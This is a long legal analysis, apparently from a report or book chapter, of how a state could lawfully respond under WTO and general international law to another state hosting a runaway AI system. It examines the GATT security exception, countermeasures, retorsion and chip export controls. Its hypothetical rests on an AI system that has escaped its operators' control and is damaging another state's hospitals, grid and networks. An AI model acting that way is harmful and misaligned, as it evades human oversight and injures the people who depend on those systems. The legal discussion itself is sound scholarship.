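| Freezing state assets | State immunity; treaty protection of property; International Monetary Fund rules on payments | Disputed |

A could immediately end its voluntary aid, refuse visas to H's officials and stop informal research exchanges. If the two states have a research treaty, A needs to check its terms. In October 2016 Russia suspended a 2013 agreement with the United States on nuclear and energy research and called the suspension a countermeasure against American sanctions. That label implied that Russia considered the suspension unlawful in itself, as Hofer points out in *The 'Curiouser and Curiouser' Legal Nature of Non-UN Sanctions*.

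A has less freedom to restrict the $10 billion of goods it trades with H each year, even by tariff. Suppose A has promised WTO members a tariff ceiling of 5% on machine parts and now charges 2%. It can raise the rate to 5% for everybody, but charging H alone 5% would break Article I, and charging it 30% would also break Article II. When the EU, the United States, Japan and others announced in March 2022 that they might withdraw most-favoured-nation treatment from Russia, they relied on their essential security interests. Russia called the step unjustified, but by that November it had not brought a WTO case.

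A has more freedom to restrict cloud computing. When a company in A rents computing power to a customer in H, it is trading in services, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) governs. GATS mainly protects foreign suppliers who want to sell into a member's market, and it has no general counterpart to Article XI for exports. So an order that only stops A's companies from serving customers in H probably breaches no treaty, unless A has made some other promise.

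H could borrow China's argument that American limits on what US persons may do for the Chinese chip industry breach GATS Article VI. That article requires members to administer their rules on services reasonably, objectively and impartially. But it applies only in sectors that the member has promised to open, and it concerns how A runs its ban rather than whether A may have one. In practice, losing access to A's cloud would not switch off the runaway system, because it is on chips the company already has in H.

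Whether A can restrict investment by H's companies depends on the wording of the treaty between A and H. Many investment treaties protect only investments that a state has already admitted. Under such a treaty, A could refuse H's companies new stakes in its chipmakers, but it could not use the same reasoning to freeze shares they already hold.

The row on state assets is the most contested. In February 2022 the EU banned transactions involving the reserves of Russia's central bank. Some scholars hold that state immunity protects a foreign state's property from any constraint, so a government can justify a freeze only as a countermeasure. Others say immunity only stops courts from seizing the property, in which case a freeze by ministers can be retorsion. The European External Action Service found no sign that the United States, Britain or the EU thought they were breaching immunity when they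 acted against the Russian central bank. In a case that Iran brought over its own central bank, the International Court of Justice held in 2019 that it had no jurisdiction over the immunity claims, so it did not settle the point.

Franchini's *Extraterritorial sanctions in response to global security challenges* (2023) adds that limits on international payments may breach Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A would be wise to keep any freeze reversible and to have its evidence against H ready, in case a tribunal takes the broader view of immunity.

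### Can lawful pressure go too far?

A measure that breaks no treaty could still break the customary rule against intervention, which forbids states to coerce one another on matters each may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

The main authority on economic pressure is still the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment, which found that the American trade embargo breached the 1956 friendship treaty but not the customary rule against intervention. The pressure was considerable, since the United States had also ended its aid and cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90%. The embargo breached the treaty because the parties had promised each other freedom of commerce, and the Court did not accept that the embargo was necessary to protect American security, as the treaty's exception required. The Court found that the sugar cut and the loss of aid had not gone far enough to defeat the treaty's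 purpose. A's chip ban would probably be a breach too if no exception applied.

Many states reject the idea that economic pressure is lawful unless a treaty forbids it. UN General Assembly resolutions from 1965 and 1970 condemn economic coercion, and since 1992 the Assembly has regularly called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba, citing non-intervention. Vladimir Putin argued in 2015 that only the Security Council may impose sanctions. In the textbook chapter *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, White partly agrees with these states. He argues that retorsion must still be necessary and proportionate, and that the Cuban embargo is unlawful coercion. Franchini is more permissive, writing that states can use retorsion at any time and for any reason, but that some sanctions probably breach the non-intervention rule because of their intensity and aims.

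General Assembly resolutions are not binding in themselves, and White concedes that state practice does not match them. Russia had itself embargoed Western farm products in August 2014, a year before Putin's remark. Given that practice and the Nicaragua judgment, an embargo on chips alone seems unlikely to count as intervention. A ban on nearly all trade with a small, dependent state would be a closer case.

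A's demand may matter as much as the size of its measure. When the European Commission proposed the EU's law against economic coercion in 2021, it described unlawful coercion as pressure to do something that the target has no international duty to do and that falls within its sovereignty. The pressure must also reach a threshold that depends on its ends and means. A is fairly safe on that test if it asks H only to stop a system that is damaging A's networks, at least if H owes A due diligence. H has a much better argument that the coercion is unlawful if A keeps its embargo until H gives up advanced AI altogether or signs a treaty it has declined to join, because those are ordinarily choices for H to make.

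### Chips made elsewhere

A's ban won't achieve much if H can buy equivalent chips from C. So A may be tempted to forbid companies in C to sell H any chip that contains A's components or is made with A's technology. American export controls already include provisions of this kind, called the foreign direct product rules. In its WTO complaint, China objects that these rules compel other members to do the same.

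Whether A may regulate C's companies is a question of jurisdiction, separate from whether the ban breaches a trade treaty. A state may normally make rules for conduct on its territory and for its own nationals, including its companies, but it needs some other recognised link to regulate foreigners' conduct abroad. Voetelink notes that American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This "deemed export" rule causes no comparable difficulty because the release happens on American soil.

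The usual example of overreach is the Helms-Burton Act, a 1996 American law that penalises people anywhere in the world who "traffic" in property that Cuba confiscated from owners who were or later became American. Congress claimed that this trafficking had effects in the United States, but Franchini finds no realistic effects and reports that most observers consider such measures unlawful. The European Communities brought a WTO complaint in 1996, alleging breaches of GATT Articles I and XI among others, but the case lapsed without a ruling. The EU still objects to the Cuba measures, although some commentators think its sanctions on Russia have made it more willing to regulate conduct abroad itself.

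A has a better case than the United States had over Cuba. The system in H is disrupting A's networks, so the effects on A are real. A can also invoke the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that threatens its essential security. Scholars disagree about how far either ground supports sanctions. A's technology in a chip is a weaker link, since international law gives a nationality to people, companies and ships but not to ordinary goods. A contract barring C's chipmaker from reselling to H would help A against that chipmaker but wouldn't bind C.

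Data centres abroad raise the same issue. If one of A's own cloud companies runs a data centre in C, A can order the company to cut off customers in H, because the company is its national. If a company from C runs the data centre on chips that it bought from A, A has to rely on effects, security or the terms of sale. Either way, A needs C's consent to send inspectors to the site. A can refuse to sell C's company more chips, but C is also a WTO member, so the refusal could breach A's Article XI obligations to C.

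C has the main grievance about this kind of overreach, and H's wrongdoing gives A no defence against C. A would do better to persuade C to ban the sales under C's own law, which removes the jurisdiction problem. C would then need its own exception under the GATT.

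## Does the WTO security exception cover an AI emergency?

GATT Article XXI probably covers State A's chip ban, because State H is refusing to stop a system that is already damaging A's networks. It probably would not cover the same ban if A only feared what a laboratory in H might build next year. A would rely on a paragraph that applies "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", and WTO panels have taken those words to mean a grave crisis, well beyond ordinary disagreement between governments. No panel has dealt with a crisis that began with a computer system.

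### What Article XXI allows

Article XXI has three paragraphs:

- **Paragraph (a)** lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.
- **Paragraph (b)** lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in three situations. The action must (i) relate to fissionable materials, which fuel reactors and nuclear weapons, or (ii) relate to trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, or (iii) take place in time of war or other emergency in international relations.
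- **Paragraph (c)** lets a member carry out its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security.

A would mainly need (b)(iii), though (b)(ii) might also help if the chips are reaching H's armed forces. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain nearly identical exceptions, so the analysis would be much the same if A cut off H's access to cloud computing.

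Most of the legal argument is about the words "which it considers" in paragraph (b). They clearly let a state judge whether a measure is necessary, and they might also let it decide what its essential security interests are. On the widest reading, which the United States defends, they even let it decide whether there is an emergency at all, which would leave a panel nothing to review.

The Nicaragua judgment is little help here because the security clause in the 1956 friendship treaty did not contain the words "it considers". The International Court of Justice could therefore decide for itself whether the American embargo was necessary, and it pointed out the contrast with the GATT.

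### Russia's transit bans

Chaisse and Olaoye point out in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (2023) that GATT members went almost seventy years without using dispute settlement to clarify the security exceptions. A panel issued the first ruling on them in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019).

From January 2016, Russia required goods travelling by road or rail from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter Russia through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. In July it banned the transit of some goods. Ukraine complained that these measures and some earlier bans violated the GATT's rules on freedom of transit. Russia invoked Article XXI(b)(iii) and argued that the panel had no power to examine the matter further.

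The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three situations in paragraph (b) exist to limit a state's discretion, which they could not do if the state could simply declare that one of them applied. Whether there is a war or an emergency is a matter of fact that a panel can check. The panel also concluded from the 1947 negotiations that the drafters had wanted to give states "some latitude" over their interests and the measures they needed, and to prevent abuse by listing the circumstances in which they could act.

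It defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic differences, even urgent ones, qualify only if they give rise to defence or military interests or to interests in maintaining law and public order.

The resulting test divides the work between the panel and the state:

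1. The panel decides whether there was an emergency and whether the state acted during it.
2. The state identifies its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they are genuine.
3. The panel checks that the measure is not implausible as a way of protecting those interests.
4. The state decides whether the measure is necessary.

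Russia passed the test even though it refused to describe the emergency directly. Instead, it asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour suffers unrest, loses control of its border and imposes sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched the facts, Russia pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's reports to the WTO that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

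The panel found this just enough. The UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia over it. The restrictions on traffic across the affected border were not so remote from the emergency that a security purpose was implausible. But the panel warned that the further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specifically a state must explain the security interests at stake.

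Two other parts of the panel's reasoning matter for A. The panel said it was irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a crisis that Ukraine blamed on Russia. The panel also did not ask whether Russia had a less restrictive option, because Russia could judge for itself what was necessary.

### Three later disputes

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar. Saudi Arabia and its allies accused Qatar of involvement in financing terrorism, according to Azaria (2022) in *Trade Countermeasures for Breaches of International Law Outside the WTO*. Saudi Arabia also stopped the Qatari sports broadcaster beIN from hiring lawyers in the country and did not prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that showed beIN's channels. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement.

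The panel applied the Russia test in 2020. It accepted that the break in relations was an emergency, and that preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers was a plausible part of ending contact with Qataris. But it saw no plausible connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute pirates, which also harmed foreign sports bodies unconnected to Qatar. Saudi Arabia therefore lost on that measure despite the emergency.

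The American defence in the steel and aluminium disputes failed at an earlier stage. In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries it needed for national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought separate complaints. The United States pointed to excess production capacity around the world, but in December 2022 the panels held that this was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

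Later that month, another panel ruled on a US labeling rule for goods from Hong Kong, which is a separate WTO member from mainland China. After China imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020, the United States required importers to label Hong Kong's products as made in China. According to Hong Kong's commerce secretary, the territory's exports to the United States were only about 0.1% of its total exports, and its government sued mainly to defend its separate status.

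The panel called Article XXI(b) only partially self-judging and looked for a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in international relations. It accepted that an emergency need not be confined to the two parties. But the United States had taken measures in only a few areas, Hong Kong's tariff treatment had hardly changed, and no WTO member had cut off diplomatic or economic relations with Hong Kong or China. Chaisse and Olaoye doubt that better evidence would have saved the American defence and read the ruling as setting a high threshold. They also cite Hitoshi Nasu, who thought the panel should have considered the negotiating history.

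| Dispute | Did the exception apply? | What happened to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Yes | WTO members adopted it on 26 April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia – IP Rights (2020) | To one measure but not the other | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the parties ended the case in 2022 |
| US – Steel and Aluminium (2022, four reports) | No | The United States appealed |
| US – Origin Marking (2022) | No | The United States appealed |

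### Appeals that nobody can hear

A panel report takes effect only when the WTO's members adopt it. Adoption is practically automatic unless the losing party appeals first, in which case adoption waits until the Appellate Body decides the appeal. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. The United States did so for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026, as McLoone (2026) reported in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

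A losing state can therefore stop a ruling by appealing, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) quotes a WTO legal official who puts the number of such appeals at 25, though many losing states choose not to appeal. Some members, including China, Brazil and the EU, have set up an interim arbitration arrangement to hear appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that the WTO's director general recently urged Indonesia to join.

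The Russia report is the only one of these rulings on the security exception that WTO members have adopted, and even an adopted report binds only the parties to the dispute. Its influence comes from later panels, which have all rejected the claim that a state can decide for itself whether an emergency exists.

If H complained about the chip ban, A could delay the case but not prevent it, because a respondent can block only the first request for a panel. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on new American duties, but Brazil can obtain one automatically by asking again in December, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). If A then lost, it could stall the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning, unless A and H had both joined the interim appeal arrangement.

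That would deny H the WTO's permission to retaliate, but H might retaliate anyway. It would also be awkward for A to escape a ruling this way while accusing H of ignoring international law. A would be better off with an exception it could defend before a panel.

### The American view, and the replies

The United States has argued for decades that each state should decide for itself whether there is an emergency and whether an action is necessary. In 2023 it told other WTO members that "it was a mistake to begin adjudicating national security at the WTO". It argues that panels are unsuited to political questions and that rulings are futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers vital to its security.

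In December 2024 the United States proposed a substitute for litigation, which IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) quotes at length. A state harmed by a security measure would bring a "non-violation" complaint instead of challenging the security claim. Such a complaint alleges that a measure has deprived the state of benefits it expected from the treaty, whether or not the measure broke any rule. The state that took the measure would not contest the complaint, as long as the other side had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would then calculate the loss, and the harmed state could withdraw tariff concessions of equal value.

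If A stopped selling H $2.5 billion of chips a year, for example, H would ask the arbitrator how much the ban had cost it and then raise its tariffs on A's goods to match. It would not argue about whether the runaway AI was an emergency.

The proposal has some historical support. In 1947 the American delegate assured Australia that a member harmed by a security measure could still seek redress, even though it could not claim that the measure violated the charter then under negotiation. The IELP Blog post welcomes the idea of immediate rebalancing but questions whether the United States is ready for all the claims that would follow, given how often it now invokes national security.

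It is unclear whether the Trump administration supports that part of the proposal. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), submitted in March, the United States again asked members to adopt an official interpretation under which a panel would only note that a state had invoked the exception. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the passage, which does not mention compensation, and asks whether the earlier offer still stands. An official interpretation needs the votes of three quarters of the members, or 125 of 166.

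The United States relied on the exception again for its 2025 tariffs. India treated the new duties on steel and aluminium as safeguards, which are emergency import restrictions for which exporters can claim compensation. The United States replied that they were security measures under Article XXI. India rejected that description and claimed the right to suspend concessions of its own. When Brazil complained about other 2025 tariffs, the United States said that national security issues were not open to WTO review. The US Supreme Court struck down the sweeping 2025 tariffs in February 2026, but it did so under American law, so its ruling does not help interpret Article XXI.

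A 2024 article, *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, describes the United States as largely alone in its position, although Russia took the same view when it was the respondent. In that case, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan and Singapore supported wide discretion for states, but only in defining their interests and judging whether a measure was needed. The EU wanted closer review even of the interests. The critics' best argument is the panel's point that a list of situations would be useless if each state could decide that it was in one.

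The American point about futility is harder to dismiss, since the United States has not changed its steel tariffs to comply with a panel. But futility is a reason for better remedies, and it doesn't show that the treaty leaves everything to the invoking state. The American reading would also help H as much as A. H could declare its AI programme an essential security interest, cut off exports of a mineral that A's chipmakers need, and argue that the panel could do no more than note the declaration.

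### Reform talks since Yaoundé

The WTO's 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March, ended without an overall declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Ministers sent reform work back to Geneva. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records no reported movement on dispute settlement reform since December 2024, when members missed their own deadline. Delegates returned to the subject on 25 September 2026, the same day the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the hundredth time.

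There is little sign of agreement on the wider reforms either. In the summer, a large majority of developing countries told the chair of the talks that the proposals lacked credibility (Kanth 2026, *Trade*). A two-day General Council meeting in October ended without concrete decisions (McLoone 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). The American interpretation therefore looks very unlikely to win 125 votes soon, and A should plan on panels applying their own test.

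### Is a runaway AI system an emergency in international relations?

Suppose first that H's government is as alarmed as A's. It has sent police to the data centre, is sharing what it knows, and has asked A for engineers. A's networks are still down, which is an emergency in the ordinary sense.

A could argue that this is already enough. The panel in the Russia case included general instability engulfing a state in its definition of an emergency, and it did not require another government to have caused it. It also counted fighting between a government and private armed groups as war. If private armed groups can create an emergency, perhaps a private company's AI system can too.

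The argument is weak because the emergency must be "in international relations", which the panel understood as political interaction, primarily among sovereign states. A panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling would look for a breakdown in relations, but A and H are cooperating in this scenario. If A wants to pause chip deliveries while the police work, it can simply ask H to agree, since under Article 20 of the ILC Articles a state cannot complain of conduct to which it has validly consented.

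H's refusal changes the position, because A's safety then depends on H's decision and the two governments are in open conflict over it. A would still have to show more than a bitter diplomatic quarrel. The panels that found an emergency relied mainly on General Assembly resolutions, sanctions by other countries and the severing of diplomatic ties. In the Hong Kong case, it counted against the United States that relations had continued much as before.

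This gives A another reason to use retorsion first. Recalling its ambassador, ending its aid programme, barring H's officials from visiting and persuading other governments to do the same all put pressure on H, and they also give A evidence of a crisis. A will have trouble persuading a panel that there is a crisis if it bans chip exports in the same week that its tourism minister signs a cooperation agreement with H.

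To rely on the exception, A does not have to prove that H's refusal was unlawful, whereas it would to justify a countermeasure. The panel in the Russia case thought it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so A could probably rely on the exception even if H were willing to act but too weak, as long as the situation had caused a serious crisis between them.

By this standard, the OpenAI incidents of 2026 fell far short of an emergency, because the affected governments treated them as problems with a company rather than disputes with the United States.

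### Dangers that have not yet caused harm

The exception does not require damage. The panel's definition includes latent armed conflict and heightened tension, which both precede fighting. The American negotiators who proposed the clause were thinking of 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but took measures it considered necessary to protect itself. If H's army announced that it would release an AI system against A's power grid, and A and its allies put their forces on alert, A would not have to wait for a power outage to rely on the exception.

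In the more likely and more difficult case, a laboratory in H is training a model that A's scientists think could escape human control. H's scientists think the risk is small, and the two countries otherwise get on. This looks like a disagreement about regulation, one of the political differences that the panel excluded. The steel rulings support this reading, since those panels refused to treat a serious worldwide problem as an emergency. A general fear of advanced AI in H, or of falling behind H, resembles steel overcapacity more than it resembles the Crimea crisis.

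That could change if enough governments treated the model as a threat to peace. A General Assembly resolution naming it, followed by sanctions from a dozen countries, would be much more like the evidence in the Russia case. A could abuse this by provoking a crisis to rely on it, because a panel that ignores responsibility for the crisis would not ask who started it. The duty of good faith should let a panel reject a defence based on a crisis that A had staged, but no panel has had to consider such a case.

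Article XXI is nonetheless more permissive than the plea of necessity in one respect: it lets a state act on an uncertain danger if relations between states are already in crisis. Hungary lost its plea of necessity over the dams partly because the dangers it feared were uncertain.

The action must also take place during the emergency. A chip ban that A introduced as industrial policy two years before the system escaped would not qualify in its original form, so A should issue a new order that refers to the crisis. The panel in the Russia case checked only that each measure had begun during the emergency, so it is unsettled how long a ban may continue after H has shut the system down. A would find it hard to defend a ban in good faith once the danger had passed.

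### What A should say, and which measures it can defend

A panel would probably demand more detail from A than the earlier panel did from Russia, because a runaway AI system is a long way from armed conflict. Citing "AI safety" would be too vague. A could say that it is protecting its hospitals, electricity grid and payment systems from a system at a named site in H, and give the dates of the attacks and of H's refusals. These examples easily fit the Russia panel's definition of essential security interests as those relating to a state's basic functions, including protecting its territory and population from external threats.

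Paragraph (a) would let A keep its intelligence sources secret, but A would be taking a risk if it said nothing else. Russia relied on (a) to avoid explaining itself, and this worked largely because the war was common knowledge. A panel would know much less about the inner workings of a data centre in H.

A should easily be able to connect the ban to its security interest, because the AI system runs on chips. The objection that H's existing chips would keep running weakens a plea of necessity, but it matters less under the security exception, because A only needs to show that the ban is not implausible as protection.

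Tariffs on unrelated goods are less certain to be covered, because they protect A only by putting pressure on H. The Russia ruling offers some support. The panel accepted one set of transit bans that protected Russia only indirectly. Those bans were meant to stop traders from evading the food import bans Russia had imposed in response to other countries' sanctions. But the panel did not say that economic pressure always counts as protection.

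A should take care that its tariffs don't benefit its own industries. If the only product to face a new duty were H's steel, and A's steelworks had been lobbying for protection for years, H could accuse A of relabelling a trade interest as a security interest, which the panel gave as a glaring example of bad faith. Measures that harm states other than H are also risky. If A's police stopped acting against counterfeits of H's products, and the same counterfeiters also copied brands from State C, A might fail the plausibility test as Saudi Arabia did.

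### Orders from the Security Council

A would avoid most of these arguments by relying on paragraph (c), but that paragraph requires an obligation under the UN Charter, which in practice means a binding Security Council decision. Paragraph (c) omits the words "which it considers", so A could not simply assert that the Charter required it to act.

Paragraph (c) would cover A's export ban if the Security Council had ordered a chip embargo, but not if it had only ordered H to shut the system down, because A would then have no Charter obligation to stop its exports. The shutdown order would still be strong evidence of an emergency under (b)(iii), as would a General Assembly resolution.

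### The exception for life and health

GATT Article XX(b) allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It doesn't require an emergency or a crisis between governments, and in that respect it seems to suit a dangerous AI system better than Article XXI does, but a panel reviews the whole defence, including whether the measure was necessary. To judge necessity, the panel considers how much the measure contributes to protecting health, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The measure must also satisfy the opening words of Article XX, which forbid disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

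In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos, which causes cancer, against a complaint by Canada. In 2007 it accepted that Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres was necessary to protect health, because retreaded tyres wear out sooner than new ones and add to the piles of waste tyres where mosquitoes breed. But Brazil still lost because of the way it applied the ban. It exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur, and its courts had let in large numbers of used tyres to be retreaded at home.

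A's chip ban would face both difficulties. H would argue that better network security or an inspection agreement would protect A's hospitals with less damage to trade, and that the ban does nothing about the chips already in H. A would also have to explain why it still sells chips to other countries with poorly supervised data centres. Azaria thinks Article XX's strict conditions make it unlikely to justify measures meant to enforce international law, and a chip ban intended to make H back down is such a measure.

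The health exception is more useful against dangers that have not yet caused harm. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body said a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. That would help A where experts disagree about how dangerous an AI model is, provided A could identify a specific risk to life and support it with serious scientific evidence.

It also fits import bans better than export bans. If H's companies put the unsafe model in cars or surgical robots, A could ban those imports to protect its own drivers and patients. A would have to apply the same standard to cars and robots running the model that came from C or from its own factories.

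## Do AI chips count as military supplies under the security exception?

Some do. GATT Article XXI(b)(ii) lets a WTO member restrict trade in weapons, and in any other goods when the trade is meant to supply armed forces. It applies in peacetime. State A could use it to stop chips going to State H's army, and probably to a company that buys them on the army's behalf. The exception fits badly when the buyer is a civilian data centre and State A fears that an AI system there will escape its operators' control.

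No WTO panel has interpreted this paragraph. In the Hong Kong labelling case, the panel remarked that (b)(i) and (b)(ii) describe areas of activity and, unlike the emergency paragraph, do not require a minimum level of gravity. So A would not have to prove a crisis in its relations with H, but would have to show who the chips are for.

### The wording, applied to a chip

The first half of the paragraph covers "traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", where "traffic" means trade. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) traces similar wording to a 1794 treaty between Britain and the United States. It also cites a 1925 convention on the arms trade, which used the phrase for items designed exclusively for warfare.

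An ordinary AI chip is not an implement of war in that sense, since the same chip can train a weather-forecasting model or a targeting system. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, whose 2021 article Jaffe relies on, would count a semiconductor built to military specifications as an implement of war and an equally powerful commercial one as "other goods". Svetlicinii and Su find no such distinction in the text, but it matters little because the second half of the provision can also cover commercial chips.

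The second half covers trade in "other goods and materials" when it takes place "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". The trade itself must have this purpose, so it is not enough that an army could use the product. Svetlicinii and Su call this the purpose test. They add that when the government imposed the restriction, it must already have had reason to believe the goods were going to a military, and can't rely on evidence it found later.

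The words "directly or indirectly" come from an argument in the 1947 negotiations. Australia wanted members to be free to conserve natural resources they considered necessary for their long-term defence plans. The American and Canadian delegates objected that this might cover almost anything. The Australian delegate asked about iron ore that would go first to ordinary smelters and later to a foreign army. The American replied that the exception would cover such a sale if the exporting member was "satisfied" that its aim, "immediately or ultimately", was military supply. As a compromise, the negotiators added "directly or indirectly". An American War Department official had suggested those words earlier, but his delegation had voted them down, partly because it feared other countries would abuse them.

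"Military establishment" probably means more than troops. In 1947 the United States grouped its armed services, along with boards for munitions and research, into a body called the National Military Establishment. A defence ministry's research laboratory should therefore count. It is less certain that a private arms factory does, and the Australian delegate doubted it.

For shipments to H, the wording seems to lead to these results:

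| Buyer in State H | Does (b)(ii) cover a ban on the sale? |
|---|---|
| The army, buying chips built for missile guidance | Yes, as implements of war |
| The defence ministry, buying commercial chips | Yes, as direct supply |
| A cloud company, buying chips to run the air force's models | Probably, as indirect supply |
| A private AI laboratory with no defence customers | No |
| The same laboratory, if the government might one day requisition its chips | Probably not, because this resembles the long-term planning that negotiators refused to include |

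### Proving where the chips go

When Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing in 1949, the United States cited the example of ball bearings. The applicant had declared them as parts for farm machinery, but American experts concluded from their size, type and precision that they were meant for aircraft or other military uses. That method works poorly for AI chips, because a chip's specifications give little indication of who will use it. A would need evidence about the buyer, such as its contracts, owners and past deliveries.

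In October 2023, the United States put 42 Chinese companies on its restricted list, claiming they had supplied American-origin circuits to Russian entities linked to the defence sector. If the claim was true, Svetlicinii and Su say, the United States could legitimately rely on (b)(ii).

Much of this evidence is secret, and A may withhold it under Article XXI(a). The United States did so in 1949, when it declined to name the goods it thought most strategic. Panels would then have to work from public sources. Svetlicinii and Su expect that a panel might accept proof that the goods had military potential, which would greatly weaken the purpose test.

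A should also specify which paragraph of Article XXI it relies on. In the Hong Kong case, the United States at first invoked the article as a whole, and the panel held that a member must identify a specific paragraph.

### China's case against the American controls

China's WTO complaint about American chip controls (DS615) could produce the first ruling on (b)(ii). In December 2022 China requested consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute. The complaint mainly targeted a rule the US Commerce Department had issued that October. The rule restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment, added Chinese chip companies to the restricted list, and limited what Americans could do to support chip production in China.

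China also objected to the wider licensing system and the 2018 statute behind it. It said the American list of controlled goods had about 2,800 items, some 1,000 more than international arrangements covered.

China claims under GATT Article I that exporters face formalities for Chinese customers that they do not face for customers in other member countries, and under Article XI that the controls are restrictions on exports. It has revised the complaint three times. In the January 2025 revision, it strengthened the Article I claim by pointing out that newer American rules presume approval for licences to countries other than China. China also argues that the United States stretches the security exception to preserve its technological leadership.

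The United States agreed to consultations but replied in January 2023 that national security issues were "political matters not susceptible to review" in WTO disputes. Pagán (2023), then the American ambassador to the WTO, repeated the point in a letter allowing Taiwan to join the consultations. The letter cites Article XXI without specifying a paragraph. The United States refused Russia's request to join, partly because of the invasion of Ukraine.

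The dispute has not moved past consultations. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists its status as "Pending", and Jaffe found in 2026 that no panel had taken it up. China could have asked for a panel after sixty days of consultations had failed to settle it.

China and the United States have also retaliated and bargained outside the WTO. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new US chip controls. In late 2025, China agreed to ease its controls on critical minerals, and the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted companies.

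China may also have reasons not to want a strict ruling. When it restricted drone exports, its commerce ministry cited the risk that buyers would convert some civilian drones to military use. If a panel ruled that potential military use does not justify restricting exports of American chips, China would find it harder to defend its drone restrictions on that ground.

If the case did reach a panel, the panel would probably decide first whether the controls breach Articles I and XI. The panel in the Russian transit case examined the security exception first, but later panels have started with the alleged breach. It would then have to decide how far the exception for military supplies extends, a question that GATT members avoided in 1949.

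### Four readings of the paragraph

Jaffe rates the American defence as "somewhere between likely and a close call". He thinks the United States has a better chance under (b)(ii) than under the emergency paragraph, under which it lost the steel and Hong Kong cases. He draws on Ikeda's test, which considers how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how sensitive and widely used they are, and whether the state imposing the restriction faces military tension. As evidence that the chips are likely to reach the military, he cites a January 2024 Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban.

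Jaffe's argument is weakest where it moves from those purchases to a ban on all sales. The report supports refusing chips to the buyers concerned and their suppliers, but it doesn't show that a sale to a Chinese hospital is meant to supply the army. The best reply is that a ban on all sales could still count as "relating to" military trade if military buyers hide among civilian ones and officials can't tell them apart. The Russian transit panel thought these words required a connection between the measure and its aim, but nobody knows how much hidden military trade would justify stopping civilian trade as well.

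Svetlicinii and Su consider (b)(ii) the right framework for peacetime export controls but think it is outdated and easy to abuse. They would apply the purpose test in two stages. A government could put a product on a control list based on evidence of a possible military application, but it would need information about a particular shipment before refusing a licence.

The first stage is hard to reconcile with their own view that potential use is not enough, because a licence requirement that lets officials refuse is itself a trade restriction. The second stage is sounder, but it would not protect a system in which officials normally refuse licences without investigating the individual buyer.

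Kim (2025), in *Chip Security*, takes a view more favourable to exporting states. The article is mainly about American subsidies for chip factories, but it briefly considers whether (b)(ii) covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Kim finds that the text does not exclude them, and reads the negotiating history as supporting a broad interpretation, with deference to the exporting state on whether goods supply a military establishment.

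The argument for deference rests heavily on the American delegate's remark about a member being "satisfied" of the purpose. But the same delegate thought Australia's wording too broad, and panels since 2019 have insisted on checking for themselves whether the conditions in the emergency paragraph exist. They would probably do the same for military supplies, though their review might be lenient.

The broadest argument is that American restrictions on AI chips are valid security measures whoever the buyer is. American officials say that China uses advanced chips to design weapons, build autonomous military systems and run surveillance. Chinese policy gives these claims some support, since it encourages private companies to supply the army directly. On this view, almost any advanced chip sold in China is an indirect military supply.

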